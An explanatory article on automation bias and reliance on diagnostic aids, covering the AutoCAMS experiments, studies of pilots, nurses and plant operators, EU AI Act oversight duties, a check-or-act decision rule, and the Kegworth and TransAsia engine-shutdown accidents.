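| Under-reliance | Ignoring or rejecting advice that would have improved the decision | The operator mutes the alarm because the last ten were false, and the bearing seizes |
| Appropriate reliance | Following advice as far as its record and the evidence justify | The meter agrees with the screen, and the technician orders the bearing |

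Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, treat accepting a diagnosis without checking it as a form of automation bias that closely resembles complacency. When this leads someone to follow a wrong recommendation, they call the mistake a commission error. A commission error differs slightly from a harmful acceptance, which requires that the person would have been right without the advice.

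A single outcome can't show whether a technician was complacent. A technician who accepts a diagnosis without checking it may be complacent even if the diagnosis is correct, and one who accepts a wrong diagnosis after making every available check may have done nothing wrong.

Many studies also measure trust, usually by asking people to rate it on a scale. *Trustworthiness and Trust* (2025), a literature review on AI tools for American nuclear plants, calls trust crucial to working successfully with such tools. But a rating describes an attitude, while the terms in the table describe behaviour. An operator may rate a system 9 out of 10 and still check every diagnosis because the plant requires it, or rate it 3 and accept every diagnosis because there is no time to check.

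### The AutoCAMS experiments

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system in a space capsule. The system regulates oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until one of nine faults occurs, such as a leaking valve or a broken sensor. A master alarm then lights up and a clock starts. The participant has to choose the right repair from a menu and control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. Meanwhile, the participant has to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon that appears about twice a minute.

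An aid called AFIRA names the fault. The tank levels, flow rates and history graphs needed to check the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then remains visible for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers know which evidence each person opened. Simple faults take two readings to verify, and moderately complex ones take three or four. The hardest require two readings and two changes to the system, because two different faults would otherwise look the same.

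In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75 per cent in the other. Most of those who followed it had not checked it properly, which suggested the remedy was to get people to open the readings.

In the first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The other three each used a different version of an aid called AFIRA. One version gave only a diagnosis, the second added a list of actions, and the third gave a diagnosis and a plan that it would carry out once the participant confirmed. The experimenters told everyone with an aid that it was very reliable but not perfect, and explicitly warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

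AFIRA then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the nineteenth wrong.

| Group | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, with the aid carrying out the repair | 5 of 14 |
| No aid (misdiagnosed the same fault) | 1 of 14 |

In total, 18 of the 42 people with an aid (43 per cent) misdiagnosed a fault that nearly everyone without an aid got right. The true rate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 29 to 58 per cent, but the difference from the unaided group is large.

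Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to check AFIRA's diagnosis, so the evidence against it had been on their screens. Manzey and colleagues say that this evidence unequivocally contradicted the diagnosis. The other seven had not finished checking.

According to the click log, participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent about as long as usual. The extra time may have been a result of catching the error, since people look longer at a number when they notice it is wrong. The difference therefore doesn't show that slower reading would have helped the others catch it.

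The second experiment tested what people had taken in. It used 88 engineering students and only the most automated version of AFIRA. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The experimenters then asked what AFIRA had diagnosed, which readings the participant had opened and what those readings had shown. From the answers, they could distinguish three causes of error.

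| Why participants followed the wrong diagnosis | Number |
|---|---|
| Incomplete checking: they had not opened every reading needed | 6 |
| Looking without seeing: they had opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Discounting: they knew the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway | 1 |

Three of the four participants who looked at the readings without taking them in said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as AFIRA's diagnosis implied. It had actually been much lower. Only four of the 77 participants who rejected the diagnosis could not recall all the readings they had checked.

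Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at. However, participants answered the questions after making their decision, so some may have seen the low flow and later misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. In either case, a plant could not rely on a record of completed checks to show that the technician took the readings into account, because it would show only that the technician opened the right graphs.

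The split between the three causes is also only a rough guide to what would happen elsewhere, because it is based on just 11 errors. But the first experiment showed a similar pattern, with 11 of 18 having opened everything. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports that in earlier studies, too, up to half of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed.

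### What one earlier failure changed

The second experiment also varied what participants experienced before the final wrong diagnosis. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave each participant either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, which made four groups of 22.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total who followed the wrong one |
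|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

Experiencing a single failure cut the error rate from 20 per cent to under 5 per cent. Manzey and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but the evidence isn't strong. A stricter, exact test shows that if the earlier failure made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time.

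People did not become more careless after a long run of correct diagnoses, although the researchers had expected them to. If anything, people erred on the side of caution.

Of the two groups that worked through the longer session, one met an early failure. That group's trust ratings dropped sharply after the failure, then recovered over the next 20 or so correct diagnoses, though they never reached those of the other group. Its members opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings on average, compared with 92.0 per cent in the group that saw no failure, and the gap lasted for the whole session. Plant managers who surveyed trust near the end would have concluded that the effect of the failure had mostly worn off, even though these participants were still checking more carefully than the others.

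AFIRA was not modern AI. It showed its diagnosis in a message window, and the experiments took place a decade before language models began to write fluent explanations for technicians. The participants were students rather than experienced plant operators, and they used the aid for hours rather than months. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how this affected the strength of their findings. Wrong diagnoses were also rare by design, so the experiments provide little evidence about how people respond to an aid that is wrong a third of the time.

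### Whether the aid was worth having

When AFIRA was right, participants with an aid chose the correct repair almost every time, while the unaided group did so about 91 per cent of the time. Users of the most automated version took 21 seconds to reach the correct repair order, compared with 28 for the other two, and kept the oxygen level in range for longer.

Over the 19 faults with AFIRA available, people with an aid would have averaged about 98 per cent correct and people without one about 91. The aid therefore improved accuracy overall, even though it misled nearly half of its users on the one fault it got wrong. A less reliable aid might not improve accuracy. Each correct diagnosis raised the success rate by about 9 points and the wrong one lowered it by about 36, so the gains and losses would cancel out if AFIRA were right 80 per cent of the time. That estimate assumes people would keep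 following wrong diagnoses at the same rate, which they probably wouldn't, since one failure made them warier. It also assumes that all misdiagnoses are equally bad.

When all groups went back to working by hand in the last block, participants who had carried out repairs themselves controlled the system better than at the start, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs controlled it slightly worse. Diagnostic skill did not decline in any group, perhaps because most participants had kept checking AFIRA's answers.

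### Pilots and nurses

The closest parallel with professionals is a 2001 study of pilots by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe. The pilots had to deal with ice building up in flight on either the wings or the tailplane. Some had an aid that indicated where the ice was, others had one that also recommended what to do about it, and a baseline condition had no aid. Both aids considerably increased the number of correct responses when they were accurate. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than without any aid, mainly because they followed the recommendation even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

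The pilots didn't have to click on anything to get that contrary evidence, so incomplete checking of the kind seen with AutoCAMS can't explain their errors. They may have missed the cues, or noticed them and overruled them.

Wrong advice hurt pilots' performance more when the aid told them what to do than when it only described the icing. Similarly, a 2007 study by Rovira and colleagues of military command decisions found that wrong advice hurt performance most when the aid named a single best option. The first AutoCAMS experiment found no such difference, but with 14 people in each group it could easily have missed one. The group with the most automated aid did tend to skip the extra changes needed to verify the hardest faults. A display that reads "outer-race defect" may therefore be a little safer than one that reads "replace the bearing", but the evidence is mixed.

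A much larger recent experiment concerned patients rather than equipment. *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), an Ohio State University press release, describes a study by Morey, Rayo and Woods of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients remotely and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would soon need emergency care. They saw vital signs and laboratory results alone, with the AI's estimate of the percentage chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both. The researchers chose some cases on which the AI did well, some on which it did moderately and some on which it did badly.

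More accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 per cent. A fall of that size makes sense if performance means how much more concern people show for emergencies than for other patients. For example, someone working alone might rate their concern at 8 on average for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a difference of 5. If misleading predictions change those ratings to 4 and 5, the difference becomes −1, a fall of 120 per cent, and the person is more concerned about the patients who are not emergencies.

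Morey and colleagues argue from this that a test of an AI system should include the people who will use it, and should measure how well they perform when the system does well, poorly and in between. A vendor's accuracy figure doesn't measure this. The study doesn't establish how large the effect would be for technicians, who can often touch the machine, take a second reading or wait. Most participants were also still in training, and the task was to rate their concern rather than treat patients.

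### When people ignore the machine

Two studies from Politecnico di Torino and Technological University Dublin used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) compared 47 participants, some with an AI system that recommended procedures and some without. They used eye tracking, smartwatches, process logs and questionnaires. The AI support improved performance and reduced workload. The paper also reports that it increased situational awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what the plant is doing and will do next, in the scenarios tested, but warns that awareness could fall and that operators could come to rely on the system too much.

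The same paper cites a 2012 experiment with clearer figures, in which Hsieh and colleagues gave 32 graduate students a system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event at a nuclear plant. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25 per cent and raised accuracy by 18 per cent. An operator who refuses this kind of help may therefore make more errors and take longer to decide.

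In the follow-up, many did refuse it. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, observed 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering master's students, in four set-ups:

- paper procedures, with alarms in no order of importance
- paper procedures, with alarms ranked by importance
- procedures on the screen
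- procedures on the screen and an AI system that suggested what to do

Many participants in the last group followed the written procedures and didn't use the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through a procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, got confused when the two seemed to conflict, and stopped using the AI. Several didn't notice its suggestions at first.

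The system's design caused part of the trouble. Early in the testing, the display had no button for accepting a suggestion, so participants couldn't tell whether the system had registered what they did, and some went back to the written procedure out of frustration. Some of the instructions also omitted how long to wait after an action. People who saw no immediate effect assumed the action had failed and tried something else, which was sometimes wrong. Similarly, a technician who raises the pump's inlet pressure might give up on a correct diagnosis of cavitation before the change has had time to take effect.

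These are observations, not measured rates. They don't prove under-reliance in every case, because a participant who solved the problem with the written procedure lost nothing by ignoring the AI. The study does show that adding a second source of advice can leave people with the new problem of deciding between the two.

### False alerts

People also learn to ignore a system that keeps flagging healthy machines. When faults are rare, most alerts can be false, and each false one the crew checks is a wasted inspection. If one alert in ten is real, a technician who checks ten has about a 35 per cent chance of finding no faults.

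Ignoring the alerts may still be a mistake. If an inspection takes an hour and a missed fault causes 40 hours of downtime, checking an alert with a 10 per cent chance of being real prevents four hours of downtime on average. But this benefit is harder for the technician to notice than the hours wasted on false alarms, because it consists mostly of failures that never happened.

Augury, a vendor of predictive maintenance, writes that it constantly hears of teams that have quietly stopped acting on most of their alerts. It gives the example of a plant with 100 machines and 500 alerts whose team can deal with only 50 a week, and it argues that the underlying problem is accuracy, not volume. This evidence is anecdotal, and Augury benefits if customers think they need a more accurate product, but simple arithmetic supports its argument. Suppose 50 of the 500 alerts are real. If the team checks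 50 at random, it will find about 5 faults. If a higher alarm threshold removes 400 alerts, including 5 real ones, the team can check half of the remaining 100 and will find 22 or 23 faults. However, the five faults behind the removed alerts will no longer trigger an alert.

In October 2026, Aviation Week's *False Alerts Test Trust In Predictive Maintenance Systems* described maintenance companies as adapting their strategies to balance accuracy and risk. One way to spare crews from false alerts is to have specialists review alerts first. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Safran launches FleetLife predictive maintenance service for aircraft* reports that specialists at Safran, a French aerospace company, will monitor the landing gear of 13 Airbus A350s for two airlines and send them maintenance recommendations. Safran tested the service on more than 600,000 flights but gave no figures for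 reduced delays or downtime. Specialists who see alerts from many aircraft can probably dismiss false ones better than mechanics who see only a few, but they can also grow tired of false alerts, and the airline might never learn what they dismissed.

Ranking alerts helps too, at least in a simulator. In the Torino study, the group with unranked alarms reacted more slowly than the other groups, opened more screens than necessary and used trial and error to work out which alarm mattered. Ranking has limits when many alarms sound at once. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them managed to ignore the others.

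### Do the remedies work?

Training with failures has the best direct evidence among the remedies tested here. After one wrong diagnosis early in the session, participants checked more thoroughly and made fewer errors. An earlier study by Bahner and colleagues found a similar benefit when participants saw the aid fail during training. A plant could do the same by including a wrong diagnosis in a drill and showing the crew which reading contradicted it.

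The drill might not protect people for long. Both wrong diagnoses in the AutoCAMS experiment occurred within a single session of at most about two hours. Only two people who had already experienced a failure made errors, both after the longer gap, but two people are far too few to establish that the protection fades. The experiment also did not test whether warier participants would reject correct advice from a less reliable aid. Too many planted failures could lead a crew to distrust the system, just as false alerts do.

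A verbal warning takes less effort, but it isn't enough. Everyone in the aided groups had received one, and 43 per cent still followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment. Without an unwarned group for comparison, we can't tell whether the warning helped.

**Showing uncertainty** should help people know when to check a diagnosis, and a study of simulated spacecraft faults gives some support to this idea. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent called Daphne in two sessions, one with the likelihood of each cause described in words and the other with numbers and detailed justifications. Each session included cases with fairly certain diagnoses and cases with uncertain ones. Participants did worse on the uncertain cases, and the numbers and justifications helped most on those cases.

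The Ohio State nursing study suggests the opposite, since its AI also gave a percentage and people followed it when it was badly wrong. The difference may be that Daphne displayed its uncertainty in the uncertain cases, while the misleading predictions in the nursing study came with no such warning. A display can only show the uncertainty that the system has estimated, so it offers little protection against a confident error, and none if the percentages are poorly calibrated.

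**Explanations** have a similar record. The Daphne study counts in their favour, but it changed the numbers and the justifications together, so it can't show which of them helped. It also varied how certain the diagnosis was and didn't test whether an explanation helps people reject a wrong one. The nursing study did test this, by showing some participants the AI's notes on the patient's data alongside its prediction. Even notes that didn't support the prediction hardly changed their ratings. Rayo said the indicator, a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the notes.

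The notes might have had more influence if the bar had been less dominant, so the display may be partly responsible for the failure. But the AutoCAMS participants had the actual readings, which are better than an explanation, and several looked at them without taking them in. An explanation probably helps more if it gives the technician something to do. "If the portable meter reads below 3, suspect the sensor" gives the technician a way to prove the diagnosis wrong, while "Regular impacts at 107 Hz" is a reason to believe it. None of these experiments compared these two kinds of explanation.

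**Having the person diagnose first** would give the technician an answer to compare with the machine's. The evidence for doing this is indirect. In the first AutoCAMS experiment, 18 of the 42 people with an aid misdiagnosed a fault that 13 of the 14 people without one diagnosed correctly, so most of those 18 could presumably have found the answer themselves. Writing down what the nitrogen flow should be before opening the reading might also make it harder to look at the reading without taking it in.

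However, people working unaided took longer and were less accurate on the faults that AFIRA diagnosed correctly. People may also become attached to their first answer and reject a correct diagnosis. Language models rejected more of a specialist's good advice when Kim showed them their own earlier answers, and people could well do the same. None of the experiments described here tested having people make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so a plant that adopts this approach should measure how often people reject correct diagnoses as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

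Another possibility is to remove the reward for agreeing quickly. In a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues with a similar life-support task, the most automated aid waited for a fixed time and then acted unless the participant vetoed it, so participants gained nothing by confirming early. They spent more time checking than people with a less automated aid, and coped better when the automation failed completely. Manzey and colleagues caution that time pressure differed between the groups and that practice had a strong effect, so the waiting period may not explain these results. Letting the aid act without confirmation would also be dangerous if the operator were out of the room.

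### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable those people to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
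- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, particularly when it gives information or recommendations for a decision
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system or stop it.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

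Most tools for diagnosing factory machines probably fall outside these rules. A diagnostic system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives the example of systems that monitor water pressure. A system can also count if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that an outside body must assess under EU product law. Software that tells a planner which bearing to order for a factory pump would usually be neither. The same software might qualify at a waterworks if people's safety depended on it, although the provider could argue that it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to aircraft, which come under separate aviation law.

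The duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. According to the National Law Review, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

Article 14 requires providers to make people aware of automation bias but sets no limit on how often those people may follow a wrong output. The AutoCAMS participants knew that their aid could be wrong, yet many still followed its wrong diagnoses. A provider that wanted evidence of effective oversight could give real operators a mixture of right and wrong diagnoses, as Morey and colleagues recommend, and count how many of each they accept.

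## Acting on a diagnosis when time is short

A plant can measure how often its operators accept wrong diagnoses, but during an alarm each operator still has to decide whether to check the diagnosis on the screen. A check can prevent a serious mistake, but it takes time, and a faulty pump keeps shaking while a technician fetches a meter.

### The check-or-act rule

Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, L the loss from acting on a wrong one, c the cost of each minute of delay and t the length of the check in minutes. Acting at once costs (1 − p)L on average. Checking costs ct, whatever the check finds. The operator should therefore check first when

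(1 − p)L > ct

which is the same as saying that p is below 1 − ct/L.

Suppose the plant responds to a bearing defect by starting the standby pump and stopping the faulty one. If the real cause is a clogged inlet that both pumps share, the standby pump will cavitate too, and the plant will lose its cooling water and shut down, at a cost of $100,000. A technician with a portable vibration analyser can identify the cause in five minutes. Each minute of delay costs $1,000, so the check costs $5,000, and the confidence threshold for acting without it is 1 − 5,000/100,000, or 95 per cent.

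If the screen shows 97 per cent, acting at once has an expected loss of $3,000, which is less than the $5,000 cost of the check, so the operator should act. But if diagnoses stated at 97 per cent are right only 90 per cent of the time, the expected loss from acting is $10,000. The operator would then apply the rule correctly and still choose the more expensive option, because the stated confidence is too high.

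Poor calibration does this kind of damage only when the stated confidence and the actual accuracy fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If a system states 85 per cent confidence and is right 70 per cent of the time, the operator should check in either case. Underconfidence can also be expensive. If a system states 93 per cent and is right 98 per cent of the time, the operator will send a technician on a $5,000 check to avoid an expected loss of $2,000.

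The threshold varies greatly with the stakes and the length of the check. In these figures, delay always costs $1,000 a minute.

| Loss from a wrong action | One-minute check | Five-minute check | Twenty-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| $100,000 | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| $1,000,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

In the top right cell, the check costs as much as the mistake it could prevent, so the operator should act at any level of confidence. The bottom row is harder to use because a plant would need about 600 confirmed diagnoses without a single error to support a claim of 99.5 per cent, and few plants have that many. Where a wrong action could cost a million dollars, the operator should make a short check whatever confidence the screen shows.

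The rule assumes that the check always gives the right answer, that acting on a correct diagnosis costs nothing extra, and that an operator who learns the diagnosis is wrong can avoid the whole loss. It also assumes that each minute of delay costs the same as the last, which stops being true near a deadline. If a protective system will stop the pump in four minutes, a five-minute check is no use, however little each minute costs.

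### When the check can be wrong

Few checks are decisive. A technician may fail to find the regular strikes of an outer-race defect because the pit is still small. Suppose technicians find no strikes in 10 per cent of cases where the diagnosis is right and in 80 per cent of cases where it is wrong, and that the true probability of the diagnosis being right is 90 per cent before the check.

| Of 1,000 diagnoses | Contrary reading | Agreeing reading |
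|---|---|---|
| 900 right | 90 | 810 |
| 100 wrong | 80 | 20 |

Of the 170 diagnoses that get a contrary reading, 90 are right, so a contrary reading lowers the probability that a diagnosis is right from 90 per cent to about 53. An agreeing reading raises it to about 98. The contrary reading is strong evidence against the diagnosis, but the diagnosis is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the operator needs to find out more.

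The calculation should include that extra work. If a contrary reading leads to a decisive inspection that takes 20 minutes, the average cost of checking first is $5,000 for the check, $3,400 for the inspections (17 per cent of $20,000) and $2,000 for the wrong diagnoses that pass the check (2 per cent of $100,000). The total is $10,400, compared with $10,000 for acting at once, so the check isn't quite worth making. It would be if the follow-up inspection took less than about 17 minutes. A decisive check would have halved the expected cost of acting at once.

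Spending five minutes on a second reading from the same faulty sensor is much less useful, because the reading would look much the same whether the diagnosis was right or wrong. If a contrary reading appeared in 10 per cent of right cases and 12 per cent of wrong ones, it would lower the probability that the diagnosis was right from 90 per cent to 88. An agreeing reading would raise it by about 0.2 points.

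More generally, a check is worth the time only if at least one of its possible results would change what the operator does next.

### How deadlines and interruptions affect people

The arithmetic assumes that people weigh advice the same way under time pressure. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do. Participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. A best answer scored 1 and a second-best answer 0.5, so the AI alone would have scored 0.70.

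In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one counting down the session and the other showing a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. Over-reliance here means the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed.

| | Score, without → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
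| AI's advice shown first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Own answer first, then the advice | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first much more likely to follow a bad recommendation. It also made the AI more useful, since people without the AI lost 15 points under pressure and people with it lost 3. Taking the AI away from people with a deadline to reduce over-reliance would have been a mistake in this experiment.

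Under time pressure, people who gave their own answer before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw the advice first, and their over-reliance was 44 per cent rather than 59. Their scores were not statistically significantly better. The over-reliance figures also include people who would have reached the same poor answer without help, so they overstate how often the advice caused it.

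An earlier experiment with 159 people alternated timed and untimed five-minute blocks and found that time pressure did not reliably increase over-reliance on advice shown first. After a timed block, participants kept working quickly even without the timer. A useful follow-up would test whether maintenance crews who handle urgent alarms in the morning also keep up that pace on less urgent problems in the afternoon.

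Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied the time pressure and the reliability of an automated aid that helped participants look for targets in a simulated drone task. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more, apparently regardless of its reliability. This improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. In related work, Rice and Keller found that people with plenty of time overruled a highly reliable aid often enough to do worse than the aid alone.

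Unlike the alien puzzles and the drone task, *Influence of Interruptions on the Diagnosis Task Performance*, by Pan, Yang and colleagues, tested the diagnosis of equipment faults, using a nuclear power simulator. Participants were interrupted during a diagnosis with a request for a plant reading, an audio task or an alarm to confirm. Complex interruptions made diagnoses slower and less accurate than simple ones did, and participants took longer to resume the diagnosis afterwards. Interruptions that resembled the diagnosis also slowed participants down but didn't make their answers less accurate. That slowdown is a concern for control rooms, where many interruptions are requests for the kind of reading an operator is already trying to interpret. Pan and colleagues call the practical implications preliminary and want tests with licensed operators.

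### Kegworth, 1989

Two air accidents illustrate the choice between checking a diagnosis and acting on it when an engine is in trouble. No AI diagnosed the fault in either accident, so they are evidence about the rule and about how people behave under pressure, not about reliance on AI.

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 flying from London to Belfast was climbing through 28,300 feet when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft shuddered and the pilots smelled burning. They throttled back and then shut down the right engine, which was working. The left engine lost power during the approach to East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft hit the embankment of a motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

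No fire warning or other alarm went off when the blade broke. But the official investigation, *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), found that the instruments showed which engine was damaged. The left engine's fan speed and fuel flow fluctuated and its exhaust temperature rose. Its vibration gauge reached the top of the scale within two seconds and stayed there for about three minutes. The right engine's readings were steady.

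The commander asked which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer began to say "left", then said it was the right one. The commander told him to throttle it back 19 seconds after the shuddering began. Neither could later name an instrument reading that had pointed to the right engine. The commander said he had inferred it was the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming from the cabin and believed that engine supplied most of the cabin's air. Trimble thinks he more likely accepted the first officer's answer.

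The crew had time to look at the two columns of engine gauges for a few more seconds before shutting down an engine. Their training required this check, and shutting down the wrong engine could mean losing the whole aircraft. Although they thought they had a fire, which is the best argument for haste, the commander ordered the shutdown 43 seconds after the shuddering began, and the crew carried it out 84 seconds after that order. They delayed because he wanted to see whether the problem settled, and radio calls took up much of the remaining time.

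Throttling back the right engine need not have been fatal. Trimble writes that it would have been entirely appropriate if the instrument readings had been unclear, because the commander could then have reduced power on each engine in turn to find the one that was shaking. But the shuddering stopped within a second or two, and the pilots took this as proof that they had picked the faulty engine. It probably stopped because they had also switched off the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and this allowed the damaged left engine to settle. Because they had changed two things at once, they couldn't tell from the end of the shuddering which engine was at fault.

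The left vibration gauge could have shown the crew their error, since it was still at its maximum. The commander rarely looked at the vibration gauges because he believed they were unreliable. That had been true of earlier models, and nobody had told him in training that the newer system was much better. The pointer was also small and sat close to a brighter display in the same colour. Trimble concludes that the crew would probably not have made the error if the gauge had come with a warning light.

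About seven minutes after the blade broke, the commander began to review the indications they had seen. Air traffic control interrupted him with a new heading, a new altitude and a change of radio frequency, and he never returned to the question. The left engine kept running for another 11 minutes. Several passengers and three cabin attendants had seen flames or sparks from it, but none of them told the pilots.

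### TransAsia 235, 2015

On 4 February 2015, a TransAsia ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, crashed into the Keelung River shortly after take-off from Songshan Airport in Taipei, killing 43 of the 58 people on board. According to AIN's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015), the pilot shut down the working left engine 46 seconds after the right propeller had automatically feathered. Feathering turns an unpowered propeller's blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag.

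The Flight Safety Foundation reports that investigators traced the accident to a spurious activation of the autofeather system, part of the aircraft's own automation. Signal interruptions in the ageing system had caused two earlier activations, neither of which led to an accident, and the airline had not properly informed its crews.

The pilots got the diagnosis right. According to the official account of the cockpit recording, quoted in Code7700's *Case Study TransAsia GE235*, the monitoring pilot called for the engine flame-out check and confirmed that the autofeather had worked. The flying pilot then said he was pulling back number one, the left engine, and did so. While he was moving the lever, the monitoring pilot confirmed a flame-out on number two. The flying pilot answered "okay" but left the lever where it was. The airspeed had already dropped to 101 knots. DW's *pilot error behind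 Taiwan crash* (2015) reports that shortly before the crash he said he had pulled back the wrong throttle.

The crew did not check the action before taking it. One pilot could have put a hand on the lever and waited for the other to agree that it belonged to the failed engine. Investigators found that the crew did not carry out the procedures for identifying and correcting the failure, FlightGlobal reports. *TransAsia Airways ATR72 600 B22816 Flight GE235* reproduces the finding that both pilots also failed to get relevant information from each other about the state of the two engines.

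The basic rule assumes that a person with the right diagnosis will act on the right component, so it leaves out this kind of error. If the diagnosis is correct with probability p and the chance of a slip is s, the probability that the action fits the fault is p(1 − s). With a 99 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis and a 3 per cent chance of grabbing the wrong lever, that probability is about 96 per cent. Once the diagnosis is accurate enough, improving it further matters less than labelling the lever or requiring a colleague to say "confirmed" before it is moved.

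The Aviation Safety Council, the Taiwanese body that investigated the accident, found that the fault appeared before the aircraft left the ground and that the crew should have abandoned the take-off at low speed. They might have avoided what followed by stopping on the runway, which would have been safe whichever engine was affected.

These two accidents can't show how often checking is better than acting fast, because investigators write long reports about crashes, while much less is published about crews who shut down the correct engine in ten seconds and landed.

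### Verify, defer or treat the symptoms

Some people would conclude from Kegworth that a responder should always verify the diagnosis. The case for this is strong when the possible loss is enormous and the check takes seconds, since no confidence score has a long enough record to justify skipping it. A fixed habit also doesn't require the responder to judge p and L during an emergency, when people are worst at it. And a responder who decides case by case will tend to skip the check when the confidence score is highest, which leaves no protection when a high-scoring diagnosis is wrong.

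The habit of always checking has drawbacks that the accident reports don't show. If 99 diagnoses in 100 are right and a check costs a twentieth of the possible loss, always checking costs five times as much on average as never checking. People can also check routinely and still miss the error. In the AutoCAMS experiments, most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first test had opened every reading they needed to check it.

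Others think the responder should defer to the machine wherever its measured record is better. This view is most convincing when the machine is compared with people under the same pressure rather than with an unhurried expert. In the puzzle experiment, the AI alone would have scored 0.70, while unaided people with a timer scored 0.51. The Kegworth commander ignored an accurate instrument because earlier ones had a poor record. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, also found that two designs that gave automation a large role worked best overall in a simulated steam-generator task, although the task was to control the equipment, not to diagnose it.

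However, people who had the AI's advice under time pressure scored 0.74 or 0.76, slightly better than the AI would have done alone. The gain came from the half of participants who followed bad advice least often, while the other half did no better than the AI. Full deference would therefore help some people and hold back others. A system's track record is also a good reason to defer to it only if the record comes from similar conditions. An autofeather system that has worked on thousands of flights can still feather the propeller of a working engine once its connections age.

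A third approach is to delay diagnosing the cause for as long as possible. Before 1979, emergency procedures at American nuclear plants generally required operators to identify the accident and then open the procedure written for it. If they misidentified the accident, they followed the wrong procedure. After the accident at Three Mile Island, where a misleading valve light had helped hide a leak, the industry moved to procedures based on symptoms. Operators watch a few safety functions, such as core cooling, and restore whichever one is failing. They can keep water flowing to an overheating core without knowing which pipe or valve is leaking.

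Cockpit checklists also include steps based on symptoms. Boeing's procedure for high engine vibration was to reduce thrust until the gauge fell below 4 units, with a note that a shutdown wasn't required. The checklist for smoke from the air conditioning had the crew switch off one part of the system at a time and see whether the smoke stopped, so each step was both a possible fix and a test of where the smoke was coming from.

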